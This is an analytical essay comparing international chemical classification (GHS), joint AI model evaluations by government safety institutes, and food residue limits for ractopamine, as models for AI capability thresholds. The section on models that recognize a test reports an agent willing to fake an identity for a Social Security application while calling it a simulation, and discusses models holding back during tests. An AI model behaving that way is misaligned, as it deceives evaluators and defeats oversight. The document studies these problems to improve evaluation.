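The United Nations' *Draft GHS* (2002) sorts acute oral toxicity into five categories, with Category 1 the most dangerous. Most of the boundaries already existed in some jurisdiction's rules. *Characteristic Properties of Dangerous Substances*, a schedule to British regulations of 1993, gives the European boundaries of the time: very toxic up to 25 mg/kg, toxic up to 200, and harmful up to 2,000. The American workplace rule classed a substance as highly toxic up to 50 mg/kg and toxic up to 500, with no category above that. American rules for consumer goods and pesticides had boundaries at 5,000.

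| GHS category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Earlier use of the upper boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Transport rules |
| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | US "highly toxic"; transport rules |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | None in the EU or US rules above (EU "toxic" ended at 200, US "toxic" at 500) |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | EU "harmful" |
| 5 | Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | US consumer and pesticide rules |

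The figure of 300 lies between the European and American limits for "toxic", 200 and 500 mg/kg, and close to their geometric mean, 316. It looks like a compromise between two conventions rather than a discovery about poisons. The value of 257 mg/kg is a good example because it falls in the range where the two conventions disagreed.

The compromise made some classifications stricter and others weaker. The 257 mg/kg substance went from "harmful" to "toxic" in Europe. In American workplaces, a substance at 400 mg/kg went from "toxic" to "harmful", while one at 1,000 mg/kg, which the old American rule had not counted as toxic, gained a warning. American workers therefore got warnings about many more substances but a weaker word on some of them, and whether this satisfied the principle of not reducing protection depends on how one reads the principle.

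The OECD's text shows the bargaining over skin irritation more openly. Testers apply a substance to three animals and score the redness and swelling on a scale that goes up to 4. The EU set the threshold for irritation at an average score of 2.0. The OECD raised it to 2.3, partly to make room for an optional class of mild irritants that started at 1.5. On a trial set of test results, the share of substances classed as irritants fell from 59 to 34 percent, and another 34 percent were classed as mild irritants. The OECD then added a rule to catch substances that badly affect only one animal, so the true share of irritants would be somewhat higher than 34 percent. It described the result as "centrist in sensitivity among existing classifications." Delegations could therefore see roughly how many substances a new threshold would reclassify before they accepted it.

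Changing a cut-off can also change duties that other laws attach to it. In late 2000, Lube Media still listed the "downstream consequences in the EU" among the open issues on acute toxicity. The new cut-offs also affected testing. OECD's *Test No. 425*, a method for estimating the LD50 with few animals, gives the agreement on them as one reason for its revision.

### What a country may leave out

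The GHS covers more hazards than any single regulator needs. A truck driver who never opens the drum has little use for a warning about years of exposure, and the UN's transport rules ignore oral toxicity beyond 300 mg/kg. Negotiators handled such differences with building blocks, the hazard classes and categories that a country may adopt or leave out but not alter. A regulator applies them as follows:

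1. It chooses its hazard classes, such as flammable liquids or carcinogens, and may leave out a whole class.
2. Within each class it chooses how many categories to adopt. It must include Category 1 and may not skip any on the way down, so it can adopt Categories 1 to 3 but not 1 and 3 alone. A few special categories, such as effects on breastfed children, stand outside the sequence.
3. It keeps the cut-offs. It may merge neighboring subcategories, such as 1A and 1B for carcinogens, but may not merge categories if that would renumber the rest.
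4. It uses the matching symbols, signal words and hazard statements, though transport regulators can do without the words.

The OECD's text is firm about the third step: different cut-offs would be "contrary to harmonisation."

Under the full UN system (GHS), a substance with an oral LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg belongs in Category 5, and its label reads "Warning: May be harmful if swallowed." REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic* shows that the EU adopted only four categories, ending at 2,000 mg/kg. The substance therefore needs no label for oral toxicity there. Oregon OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (2024) reproduces the American workplace rule, which also has four categories and gives the same result. Both the EU and American rules follow the GHS correctly, but a manufacturer that ships the substance to a country with all five categories has to add the warning.

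Little protection is lost in this case. Category 5 is for substances of low toxicity that might still endanger vulnerable people, and the GHS discourages new animal tests in that range. But someone who looks at the unlabeled drum in Rotterdam can't tell whether the substance is harmless or belongs to a category the EU left out.

Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues (2011), in *A Comparison of Mandatory and Voluntary Approaches*, found that the EU had adopted most of the building blocks. Its omissions included the mildest categories of flammable liquids, acute toxicity and skin irritation. The rule against skipping categories limits such omissions to the mild end of a class, but it doesn't prevent a regulator from omitting a whole class, including its most severe category.

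### Different editions and different classes

The American workplace rule omits the environmental classes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which is responsible for the rule, protects workers and has no mandate over the environment. UNITAR notes that other workplace regulators may also lack jurisdiction over environmental hazards. A chemical in the most severe category for aquatic life therefore needs an environmental warning on its European label but not on its American workplace label.

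Countries also use different editions of the GHS. The UN revises it every two years, and governments adopt new editions when their own procedures allow. OSHA's *International Programs* records that the United States followed the third edition from 2012 and in 2024 moved to an update based mainly on the seventh, which was then seven years old. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) reports that Australia completed its move from the third to the seventh in January 2023. Canada went from the fifth to the seventh, with parts of the eighth, and South Africa was working on alignment with the tenth. The UN published the eleventh edition in September 2025, according to Trace One's *The eleventh revision of GHS has been published*. GHS Pictograms (2026), an anonymous reference site and so a weak source, stated in May 2026 that no major jurisdiction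 had yet made that edition binding.

This drift has not affected the core of the agreement. The first four boundaries for oral toxicity are the same in the 2002 draft and in current European and American rules. Editions differ more in newer or revised classes, such as aerosols and chemicals under pressure.

The EU has also added its own classes through a regulation that the European Commission adopted in December 2022. They cover endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, and chemicals that persist in the environment and either accumulate in living things or spread through water and soil. MSDS-Europe's *Newsletter 2025/2* (2025) explains that these classes have their own hazard statements, with codes that begin with "EUH", which identifies them as European. The classes began to apply to mixtures in May 2026, according to MSDS-Europe's *CLP 2026*.

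The building-block rules do not obviously forbid such additions, since they require consistency only for hazards that the GHS covers. But the EU now has finished classes to defend, while other countries are still asking whether they need new classes at all. HEJSupport (2026), an environmental campaign group, attended a UN working-group meeting on endocrine disruptors in May 2026. It reported that the EU and the United States were still choosing substances for a comparison meant to show whether existing GHS classes already cover endocrine disruption. If the comparison finds a gap, work on a common class could follow in 2027 and 2028.

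European governments handled chemicals that contribute to global warming differently. CIRS Group, a consultancy, reports that Austria, the EU, Finland, Germany and Britain proposed a hazard class for them at the UN, and the UN committee adopted one in its 2023–2024 round of work. That gave every country the same definition from the outset, though none has to use it.

Adoption is wide but far from universal. According to a July 2025 statement to ECOSOC (2025), the UN's Economic and Social Council, over 70 countries, including major chemical producers, had adopted the GHS or were working to implement it. UNITAR cites a UN estimate that the system is still not operational in more than 120 countries, most of them developing. Governments first hoped to have it fully working by 2008 and now aim for 2030. Some voluntary adopters later made it compulsory. *GHS Implementations report 2019* (2019),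 from the European chemical industry's association, Cefic, listed South Africa as a voluntary adopter, and three years later South Africa made the system mandatory in workplaces. The same report still listed India, which had started the harmonization process in 1989, as an "emerging" adopter.

### A common description with national duties

The most important decision in the GHS was to harmonize how hazards are described and leave the response to each country. According to its text, the GHS is not intended to harmonize risk assessment or risk management decisions, such as limits on workers' exposure. Bans also remain national. Any country applying the criteria would classify asbestos as a known human carcinogen, yet the EU banned it in 2005 and the United States kept importing it for well over a decade afterward. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* explains that the GHS has no harmonized training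 requirements, so the United States wrote its own and told employers to retrain workers within two years.

This division arguably made agreement possible. A common exposure limit would have forced negotiators to confront every difference in regulatory culture at once, including the American rule, dating from the benzene case, that regulators must find a significant risk before setting a workplace limit. A common category requires no such finding. Even with the duties left out, negotiators took a decade to get from Rio to adoption.

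The talks offer some evidence for this view, because at one point they moved from hazard into risk. Some countries label consumer products according to how likely they are to injure someone, while others hold that buyers have a right to know about any hazard. The ILO's 2001 draft recorded "a broad range of opinions" and referred the matter to a separate working party. The GHS still has no single answer, but it includes an annex on labeling by likelihood of injury for authorities that want to use it.

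None of this proves that a treaty with common duties would have failed, since nobody tried one. Trade also gave governments a reason to adopt the system without a treaty. Ta and colleagues cite a 2006 study for the European Commission which estimated that delaying adoption of the GHS would cost the EU about €224 million in exports and €184 million in imports.

Critics on the other side complain that the GHS left a patchwork of rules, and for exporters it did. According to the GHS text, they still have to meet each importing country's requirements. Ta and colleagues found differences even within shared categories. When classifying a mixture, the EU counts an ingredient from the three most toxic categories if it makes up at least 0.1 percent of the mixture, while the GHS threshold is normally 1 percent. The GHS allows a lower threshold where there is reason to suspect that a smaller amount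 matters, and Ta and colleagues regard the EU's differences as within the rules. But a company could still end up with two classifications for one product.

On balance, the patchwork is a much smaller problem than the one it replaced. In 2000, two labels on the same substance could contradict each other. Among countries that apply the GHS, one label may now lack a warning that another has, but the difference is usually predictable from the building blocks each country adopted. Regulators can still reach different conclusions from identical criteria, which is a separate problem. The complaint about the patchwork is most justified for hazard classes that a country leaves out and for the many countries that have not adopted the system.

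### A ladder of capability levels for AI

The equivalent for AI would be a common scale of capability levels. Each class would be a kind of danger, such as cyber offense, and each category a level of ability within it. Governments would agree on what each level means, but each would decide for itself what developers must do when a model reaches it.

Suppose a model at level 2 can complete an attack on a poorly defended network, and a model at level 3 can do the same against a well-defended one. One country might require only notification at level 2 and safeguards at level 3, while another requires safeguards at both. The two countries would still mean the same thing by "level 2," and each could use the other's findings.

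If a ladder like this had existed in April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would probably have had the same cyber level. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have responded differently to the same rating, OpenAI with safeguards and Anthropic with a restricted release.

Several existing rules can accommodate common levels. Companies could write the levels into the frameworks they already publish under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. In China, a model's level could help determine the grade each application receives under the draft standard.

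Negotiators could also borrow the OECD's method for setting class boundaries. They would list the thresholds that companies and governments already use, put a boundary at or near each important one, and classify a common set of existing models under the draft. Each delegation could then see which models would move to a higher or lower class, as the OECD's experts could with skin irritants.

Some of the GHS rules would need changing for AI. Category 1 can always mean the worst poisons because toxicologists don't expect to need a category above it. AI developers keep building more capable models, so the numbering should start at the lowest level and leave room for higher ones. Governments should also hesitate to let countries omit whole classes, because that would allow the same kind of gap as in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which has no cyber threshold.

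A larger difference is that some AI harms cross borders, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. Letting each country choose its own duties works tolerably well for chemicals, because a warning label in Portugal protects Portuguese workers whatever Korea does, but it works less well for these harms. Governments would learn from a ladder that a dangerous model exists, but none would be obliged to act. For the highest levels, they would probably also need to agree on a minimum response, which the GHS does not include.

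The analogy with chemicals is weakest on measurement. A pure substance's toxicity doesn't change, so the GHS can accept old test data instead of requiring new tests. A model's measured ability, by contrast, depends on the tools it has, how testers prompt it and how much computation they use. It can also rise after release if someone writes better software around the model.

Toxicity results also depend on test conditions, but toxicologists have ways to correct for them. The GHS bases its inhalation categories on four-hour exposures. If an old test lasted one hour, the regulator divides the result by 2 for gases and vapors, or by 4 for dusts and mists. AI evaluators have no accepted way to convert results between a test with a $10 computation budget and one with a $1,000 budget.

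The GHS even has a formula for combinations. If each ingredient *i* makes up *C*ᵢ percent of a mixture and has an acute toxicity estimate *ATE*ᵢ, usually its LD50, then the estimate for the mixture follows from

100 / *ATE*(mixture) = Σ (*C*ᵢ / *ATE*ᵢ)

For a 10 percent solution of the 257 mg/kg substance in water, the formula is 100 / *ATE* = 10 / 257, which gives an estimate of 2,570 mg/kg. The undiluted substance is in Category 3, but the solution is in Category 5, and a European or American regulator would not classify it for oral toxicity. No such formula predicts what an AI model can do once a user connects it to a search engine, a laboratory robot or a hundred copies of itself.

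The principle of accepting old data would therefore apply to AI only for findings that a model has a capability. If testers show that a model can complete an attack, the finding holds as long as the model stays the same. A failed attempt shows only that the model did not complete the attack with the tools, prompting and budget used in the test. A capability level should include those conditions and the date of the test, and regulators should treat a low level as provisional.

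## Getting the same result from the same criteria

Regulators who share the GHS criteria can still put the same chemical in different categories. The GHS sets out what kind of evidence makes a chemical a known, presumed or suspected carcinogen, but regulators choose which studies to use and how much to trust each one. The government institutes that test AI models had a similar problem as soon as they began testing together.

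### Four official lists of chemicals

Some governments publish lists of chemicals they have already classified, so that companies don't each have to classify them. *Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System* (Yazid, Goh and Mokhtar, 2020) compares the mid-2018 lists of the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand. It covers 147 chemicals from Malaysia's list, the shortest at 229, and compares their classifications for three long-term hazards: cancer, mutagenicity (genetic damage that can pass to offspring) and reproductive toxicity.

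| Hazard | Chemicals counted | Same result on all four lists | Malaysia matches EU | Malaysia matches Japan | Malaysia matches New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 143 | 77 (54%) | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Mutagenicity | 146 | 96 (66%) | 99% | 75% | 83% |
| Reproductive toxicity | 145 | 53 (37%) | 99% | 46% | 73% |

The counts leave out the few chemicals on which Malaysia matched nobody.

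These figures overstate the agreement. Malaysia's results are almost identical to the EU's, probably because the Malaysian regulator had limited resources and drew on existing lists, so the study effectively compares three independent lists. In at least 58 of the 77 matches on cancer, all four jurisdictions marked the chemical "not classified," meaning that none considers it carcinogenic. They therefore agreed on a carcinogen and its category at most 19 times.

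Some of the disagreement only reflects gaps in the lists. *Observations* (Susa-Anderson, 2017), a presentation from the chemical-data company ChemADVISOR, compared carcinogen classifications in the EU and Japan. Japan listed 331 carcinogens that the EU did not, but the EU had not classified 271 of those for any hazard. The 240 substances that both had classified as carcinogens are a fairer test. They chose the same category for 136, the EU was stricter on 65, and Japan was stricter on 39. In 95 of the 104 disagreements, one side presumed that the substance causes cancer in humans (Category 1B) and the other only suspected it (Category 2).

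Yazid and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to data and expert judgment. The GHS does not prescribe which data to use, and toxicologists weigh conflicting studies differently. The EU, for example, classifies one borate compound as a suspected carcinogen, while Japan's list has no classification for it because the Japanese experts had no data. Japan's list is optional, so two importers could legally supply the same workplace with the same chemical under different labels. Yazid and colleagues consider omitted categories a smaller problem because countries have adopted similar building blocks.

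Lists also go out of date. *Regulatory list classifications vs. classification based on reliable published data*, a poster by Wells, Schramm and Sica from the software company SAP, used published studies to reclassify more than 600 listed substances. It classified many as more hazardous than the official lists did. The reason for the difference was seldom clear, because most of the lists don't explain their classifications.

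### A trial run for a global list

One remedy is a single shared list of chemical classifications. UNITAR raised the idea at the UN in 2008, after finding that four existing lists classified toluene, a common solvent, differently. In 2014 the UN's GHS subcommittee asked the OECD to coordinate a trial. The OECD's *Report on the Pilot Project on Assessing the Potential Development* (2016) describes the procedure. For each chemical, a sponsor collected the data and proposed a classification for every hazard. About ten countries and organizations sent comments on a standard form, and the sponsors answered them in writing. The participants then settled the remaining points in online meetings.

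| Chemical | Sponsor | Sponsor's working days | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimethyltin dichloride | European Chemicals Agency | 41.75 | 38 |
| Dicyclopentadiene | Russia | 43.5 | 217 |
| Dibutyl phthalate | United States | 28.5 | 118 |

Sponsors spent 38 working days on average, and reviewers about five each. The work took 18 to 20 months from the choice of chemicals to the final reports, partly because the participants had to design the report form as they went.

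The experts agreed on all three chemicals. The hardest question was whether dimethyltin dichloride is a presumed or only a suspected danger to unborn children, the same distinction that most often divides the EU and Japan on cancer. They chose "suspected". For dicyclopentadiene, tests on rats supported Category 4 for oral toxicity, and tests on mice supported the more severe Category 3. The experts chose the mouse result, reasoning that the more cautious result should be used when nobody knows which species better resembles humans. Japan had used the rat data and published Category 4. Regulators can apply a convention like this to the next chemical without another meeting, which makes it more useful than a single classification.

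Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. Susa-Anderson points out that one study of dibutyl phthalate gave an oral LD50 of 4,840 mg/kg in mice, which falls in GHS Category 5. The pilot left the chemical unclassified for oral toxicity, on the grounds that Category 4 ends at 2,000 mg/kg. The American sponsor had apparently applied the American rules, which have no Category 5, and if so, the mistake remained after 118 comments.

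The pilot did not lead to a global list. By 2017 the subcommittee had not adopted even the three trial classifications. Susa-Anderson reports that many of its experts wanted to start on a non-binding list, but others worried about duplicating national lists and about the effect on legal duties at home. The European Commission was wary of a global process running in parallel with its own. Yazid and colleagues found that the subcommittee did not discuss the subject at a 2018 session, and that no global list existed by 2020.

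The workload was a serious obstacle, since the 4,251 chemicals on the EU's list would take sponsors more than 700 person-years at 38 days each. But the recorded objections were mostly about authority. A government that already has a trusted list with laws attached to it gains little from a second one and might have to explain every difference between them.

### When AI institutes ran the same tests

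The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES.

In a first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American institute measured 96.4 percent correct answers, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. The three teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long a response it allowed. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

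On a reading-comprehension test, the same model scored 82.7 when the United States tested it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 73.3 when Britain did, although none of the testers had made a mistake. The American testers had let the model reason step by step and had spent time refining their instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The highest score is probably the most relevant one for a capability threshold, but that score depends partly on how much effort the testers put in.

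#### Languages and graders

The network ran two larger exercises in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of them, which tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled harmful requests safely in ten languages. On average, 85 percent of one model's responses were acceptable, and 74 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly somewhat worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points.

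Translation and legal differences each account for some of the variation. One prompt used copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as an example of a copyright violation. Canadian reviewers working in Cantonese noted that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt did not test for anything illegal there.

The grading also introduced differences. Testers often use a second AI model to grade responses because reading thousands of them by hand is slow. In this exercise, the AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Most often, the grader had accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

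#### Agents

Disagreement grew when the institutes tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as email or a browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of fraud and data leaks in nine languages. Two AI graders disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Agents sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English, apparently because they could not use the tools well enough to do the harm. The Canadian team expected this difference to disappear as the models improved.

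In the same exercise, the British, Australian and EU teams also tested models on hacking puzzles, varying one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Models allowed to process twice as much text per attempt solved almost no extra puzzles, though Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models might make better use of the higher limit. More randomness in the output worsened one model's results but not the other's. The choice of puzzles mattered most. The better model succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on one set and about a tenth on the other.

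Faulty test environments also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or failed downloads, in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. In one puzzle the instructions named the wrong file, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A regulator who saw only the totals would have mistaken these failures for a lack of ability.

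The widest gap came from a test described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Singapore and South Korea ran the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios on the same three models, ten times each.

| Model | Runs with no safety failure, Singapore | Runs with no safety failure, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 35% |
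| B | 36% | 14% |
| C | 14% | 3% |

The institutes attribute their different results to differences in their test set-ups and in the software that connects a model to its tools. Both ranked the models in the same order, which is enough for a customer choosing between them. But whether a model meets a threshold depends on its score. If a rule required an agent to handle data safely in at least half of its runs, Model A would pass in Singapore and fail in South Korea.

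The gap also depends on how testers combine the results. Model A met 84 percent of individual safety conditions in Singapore and 79 percent in South Korea. But a run counts as fully safe only if the agent meets every condition, so small differences on individual conditions add up. Negotiators therefore have to agree on a scoring method as well as a test.

### What the institutes changed

The network corrected some of these problems from one exercise to the next. For the third, it used two AI graders instead of one and hid their ratings from human reviewers during the review. Singapore and South Korea then replaced broad questions, such as whether an agent had disclosed anything sensitive, with narrow ones, such as whether it had disclosed a password-like key in an email. Human reviewers in each country still disagreed with the AI grader on 18 percent of the safety judgments they checked.

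In early 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They include reporting uncertainty and describing methods fully enough for others to repeat a test. The American institute, CAISI (2026), called the consensus "preliminary."

The first common guidance followed in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to record the model version, the company hosting it and all settings, to refine their prompts on questions that are not used for the reported results, and to investigate scores that differ widely from published ones. It requires the same grading criteria for every model but allows different prompts when testers want to find out what a model can do.

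The guidance covers automatically graded tests of models. It leaves out tests of agents, assessments by specialists, and uplift trials. These methods matter most for thresholds on hacking, biological weapons and autonomous replication. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network intends to give particular attention to agents next.

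### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In the third joint exercise, one agent was willing to create a false identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, while describing the task as a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English-language cases in which an agent appeared aware that its surroundings were artificial.

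A model may look more dangerous in a test than it would be in use. For a capability threshold, it is worse if a model holds back during the test and seems less capable than it is. If every laboratory used the same artificial environment, they could all get the same low score and take their agreement as confirmation that the score is right.

To make their scenarios more convincing, Singapore and South Korea replaced obviously invented details, such as the phone number 123-45678-9, and had another AI model play the customer. The simulated customers sometimes made up facts or asked for things outside the task, which made runs harder to compare. Making tests more realistic can therefore make them less repeatable. NAAIMES asks testers to report any sign that a model has recognized a test, but cautions that the absence of such signs doesn't prove the model was unaware.

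### Five ways to make laboratories agree

The first step is a written protocol that specifies the tasks, the number of attempts, the computation budget, the grading and the method for combining results. For tests of a model's best performance, the protocol should fix how much effort testers put into prompting instead of the prompt itself. Otherwise the result would depend on whose model the prompt happens to suit. The main risk of a common protocol is that every laboratory would repeat any error in it, so laboratories should be free to add their own tests, provided that they report the common one separately. The need for secrecy also makes a protocol harder to share, because publishing a test on biological weapons could help people who want to build them, as well as developers who want a good score.

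Laboratories could check whether they are following the protocol in the same way by running the same few reference models, with fixed weights, before testing a new model. A laboratory whose scores fell outside an agreed range would look for errors in its testing. Tests of Llama provided such a check by accident in 2024, when they exposed the error in Singapore's software. The checks would take computing time, and the network would have to replace the reference models as the technology advances, because results from a weak model don't show whether a laboratory can get the best performance out of a strong one.

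Laboratories should not use reference models to convert one another's scores, because the gap between two laboratories' scores can vary from model to model. Singapore's figures for Models A and B were both 22 points above South Korea's, but subtracting 22 from its figure for Model C would give an impossible score of minus 8 percent.

Blind repetition, in which a second laboratory tests the model without knowing the first one's result, is the most convincing check and among the most expensive. Singapore's team knew the other scores when it looked for its error in 2024, and a team in that position has little reason to keep looking once its numbers match. Repetition roughly doubles the cost of testing and requires the developer to give a second government access, so it makes most sense for models close to a threshold. Governments would also need a rule for conflicting results. A well-documented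 demonstration that a model has a capability should normally outweigh a failed attempt to show it.

A shared list of verdicts would be more manageable for AI than for chemicals, because developers release only a few advanced models each year. But the list would have to keep up with new models. OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capabilities only four months after the GPT-5.5 results, and a process as slow as the OECD's would mostly classify models that developers had already replaced. To be useful, the list would need provisional entries, with reasons, within weeks. Governments might still resist it for the same legal reasons that held up the chemical list.

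The last option is for countries to accept one another's tests. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted chemical safety data that laboratories in other member countries produce with agreed methods and under inspection, but they draw their own conclusions from it. Accepting the other country's conclusions as well would save more work but carry a greater risk, because developers would take their models to whichever laboratory gave the most favorable results, which for Model A would have been Singapore's.

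Governments could limit this risk by treating another country's finding that a model had crossed a threshold as binding until a repeat test overturned it, while remaining free to recheck any model that another country had cleared. Wells and colleagues note that China already takes a similar approach to chemicals, treating its official classifications as minimums, so a company must apply at least the listed category. Developers would reasonably object that one careless laboratory could delay a release everywhere, so the repeat test would need a deadline.

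Combining a protocol with reference models is the cheapest option, and it would have caught most of the errors in the joint exercises. China could also take part, although it is not a member of the network. For tests that are safe to publish, a Chinese laboratory could download the same open models, follow the same protocol and post its scores before any government had agreed to accept them.

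## Deriving a shared number: food residue limits and an attempt for AI

Two laboratories that follow the same protocol can agree on a model's score, but governments still have to decide what score is too high. Food regulators face a similar decision when farmers give animals drugs that leave traces in the meat. They use a standard method to calculate a maximum residue limit, the highest concentration of a drug that a food may contain.

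### Who estimates and who decides

Governments adopt international food standards in the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex). For the science on veterinary drugs, Codex relies on JECFA, a committee of independent experts who estimate how much of a drug people can safely consume and recommend residue limits. A Codex committee of government delegates decides whether to forward those limits to the full Commission, which decides whether to adopt them. Adoption is the last of eight steps, according to the newspaper article *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012).

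Ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, was a hard test of this division of labor. The EU has banned drugs of its type as growth promoters since 1996, so the European Commission at first opposed the limits. *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009), from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), reports that the delegates noted that the ban was not a scientific argument and forwarded the limits anyway. The Commission then asked EFSA whether there were scientific grounds for doubting JECFA's assessment. The division protects the estimate from politics, but it also encourages governments to look for scientific reasons, which may still be good ones, for positions they already hold.

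Codex adopted the limits in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). JECFA had recommended the same limits in 2004.

### From a heart study to a limit for kidneys

Ractopamine acts on the same receptors as adrenaline, so its effect on the heart is the main concern. JECFA first assessed it in 1992 but set no acceptable intake, because it could not identify a dose without effect from the data. It asked for more data, including human data, and reassessed the drug in 2004. *Ractopamine (addendum)* (Ungemach) covers the first three steps of the calculation, and *Ractopamine Hydrochloride* (MacNeil and Soback) covers the other two. Quantities are in micrograms (µg), or millionths of a gram.

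1. Find the highest dose without effect. Six healthy men took single doses of 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 milligrams, two days apart. JECFA found no effect on the heart at 5 milligrams, which is 67 µg per kilogram of body weight for a man of 75 kg.
2. Choose a safety factor. JECFA used 10 for differences between individuals and another 5 to protect sensitive people and allow for the small study, which makes 50.
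3. Divide to get the acceptable daily intake. 67 / 50 = 1.34, which JECFA rounded to 1 µg per kilogram of body weight. A person who weighs 60 kg can therefore consume up to 60 µg a day.
4. Measure the residues in treated animals and set a limit for each tissue. Farmers usually slaughter pigs 12 to 24 hours after the last medicated feed, so JECFA used residues at 12 hours. Pig kidneys contained 27.6 µg/kg on average, with a standard deviation of 22.1. JECFA added three standard deviations and multiplied by 0.89 to convert from the drug's salt to the drug itself. The result is about 84, and JECFA recommended a limit of 90. The same method gave 40 for liver. Muscle and fat contained so little that JECFA set their limits at 10, twice the smallest amount that ordinary laboratories could reliably measure.
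5. Check the limits against a diet. JECFA assumes a standard daily "food basket" containing 500 grams of meat, fat and offal, all with residues exactly at the limit.

The laboratory test detects only ractopamine itself, but animals convert much of the drug into other compounds. JECFA therefore multiplied the liver figures by 5 and the kidney figures by 6.

| Tissue | Eaten per day | Residue at the limit | Correction | Resulting intake |
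|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 50 g | 90 µg/kg | × 6 | 27 µg |
| Liver | 100 g | 40 µg/kg | × 5 | 20 µg |
| Muscle | 300 g | 10 µg/kg | none | 3 µg |
| Fat | 50 g | 10 µg/kg | none | 0.5 µg |
| Whole basket | 500 g | | | 50.5 µg |

The total is 84 percent of the acceptable 60 µg, so the limits passed.

JECFA based its limits for ractopamine on the residues that remain when farmers use the drug as directed. It used the acceptable intake only to check those limits, not to calculate how much ractopamine a kidney could safely contain. A residue limit therefore reflects both normal farming practice and a judgment about safety.

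The later steps can change the result as much as the toxicology does. In 2006 JECFA recalculated the daily intake using typical residues instead of the residue limits and got 9 µg, less than a fifth of the earlier figure. The US rule, *Ractopamine* (2019) in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets an acceptable intake of 1.25 µg per kilogram of body weight, only a quarter higher than JECFA's. But it allows 50 µg/kg in pig muscle, five times the Codex limit, and 150 µg/kg in pig liver, nearly four times the Codex limit.

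### The objection to six volunteers

EFSA agreed with JECFA that ractopamine is unlikely to cause cancer and that the assessment should rest on human data, but it rejected the human study as a basis for any number. The study was a preliminary trial to choose doses for a larger one, and the researchers had not concealed who was taking what. With six men, it had a less than 20 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in the heart's output. The usual 80 percent chance would have required about 60 men. The researchers also based the analysis on readings taken an hour after each dose, although most effects peaked later. The volunteers were healthy and aged 19 to 26, whereas 10 to 15 percent of the population has cardiovascular disease.

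EFSA then treated 5 milligrams as a dose that did have an effect and tried to estimate a lower, harmless dose statistically. It could not do so because the data did not rule out an effect at any dose above zero. EFSA concluded that the study could not support an acceptable intake or residue limits.

JECFA's secretariat replied that the assessment had considered several studies that supported one another and did not depend on a single study. This is according to the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which had an interest in the outcome because it represents the United States, where farmers use the drug.

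The reply is partly right. Monkeys given ractopamine for a year showed no effect at 125 µg per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 100, the usual safety factor for animal studies, gives 1.25, the American figure and close to JECFA's. However, EFSA distrusted the monkey studies too, because animals that take such a drug every day can become less sensitive to it, while a person might eat a single contaminated meal. Dogs also reacted at lower doses than monkeys did, and only the 2 µg dose left them unaffected. JECFA considered monkeys a better guide to humans, but EFSA thought there was too little evidence to say so.

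The 67 in the calculation came from the six men, whatever support the other studies gave, and the margin was thin. For one measure of heart function, the study's confidence interval for the no-effect dose extended down to 35 µg per kilogram, which EFSA mentioned as another possible starting point. With the same safety factor of 50, the acceptable intake would have been 0.7 µg per kilogram, or 42 µg a day for a 60 kg person. The standard basket, at 50.5 µg, would have failed the check.

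### The objection from Chinese diets

China objected to the diet and the residue data. Its delegation pointed out that many people in Asia eat lung, stomach, heart and intestines, none of which are in the standard food basket. It also submitted studies of pigs from Wuhan, Beijing and Guangzhou, and Codex asked JECFA to review them.

In its reply, published by FAO (2010), JECFA used the Wuhan study, which had the highest residues in the tissues in the standard food basket. With typical residues and that basket, the daily intake came to about 31 µg, roughly half the acceptable amount. JECFA then varied the diet using Chinese survey data, which suggested that the heaviest consumers might eat about 250 grams of liver or 200 grams of kidney a day. Replacing all the offal in the basket with that much liver left the intake at 31 or 32 µg, but replacing it with that much kidney raised the intake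 to 61 µg, just over the acceptable amount. In a simulation of 80 years of daily meals, the kidney eater exceeded the acceptable intake on about half the days, compared with less than 2 percent for a person on the standard diet.

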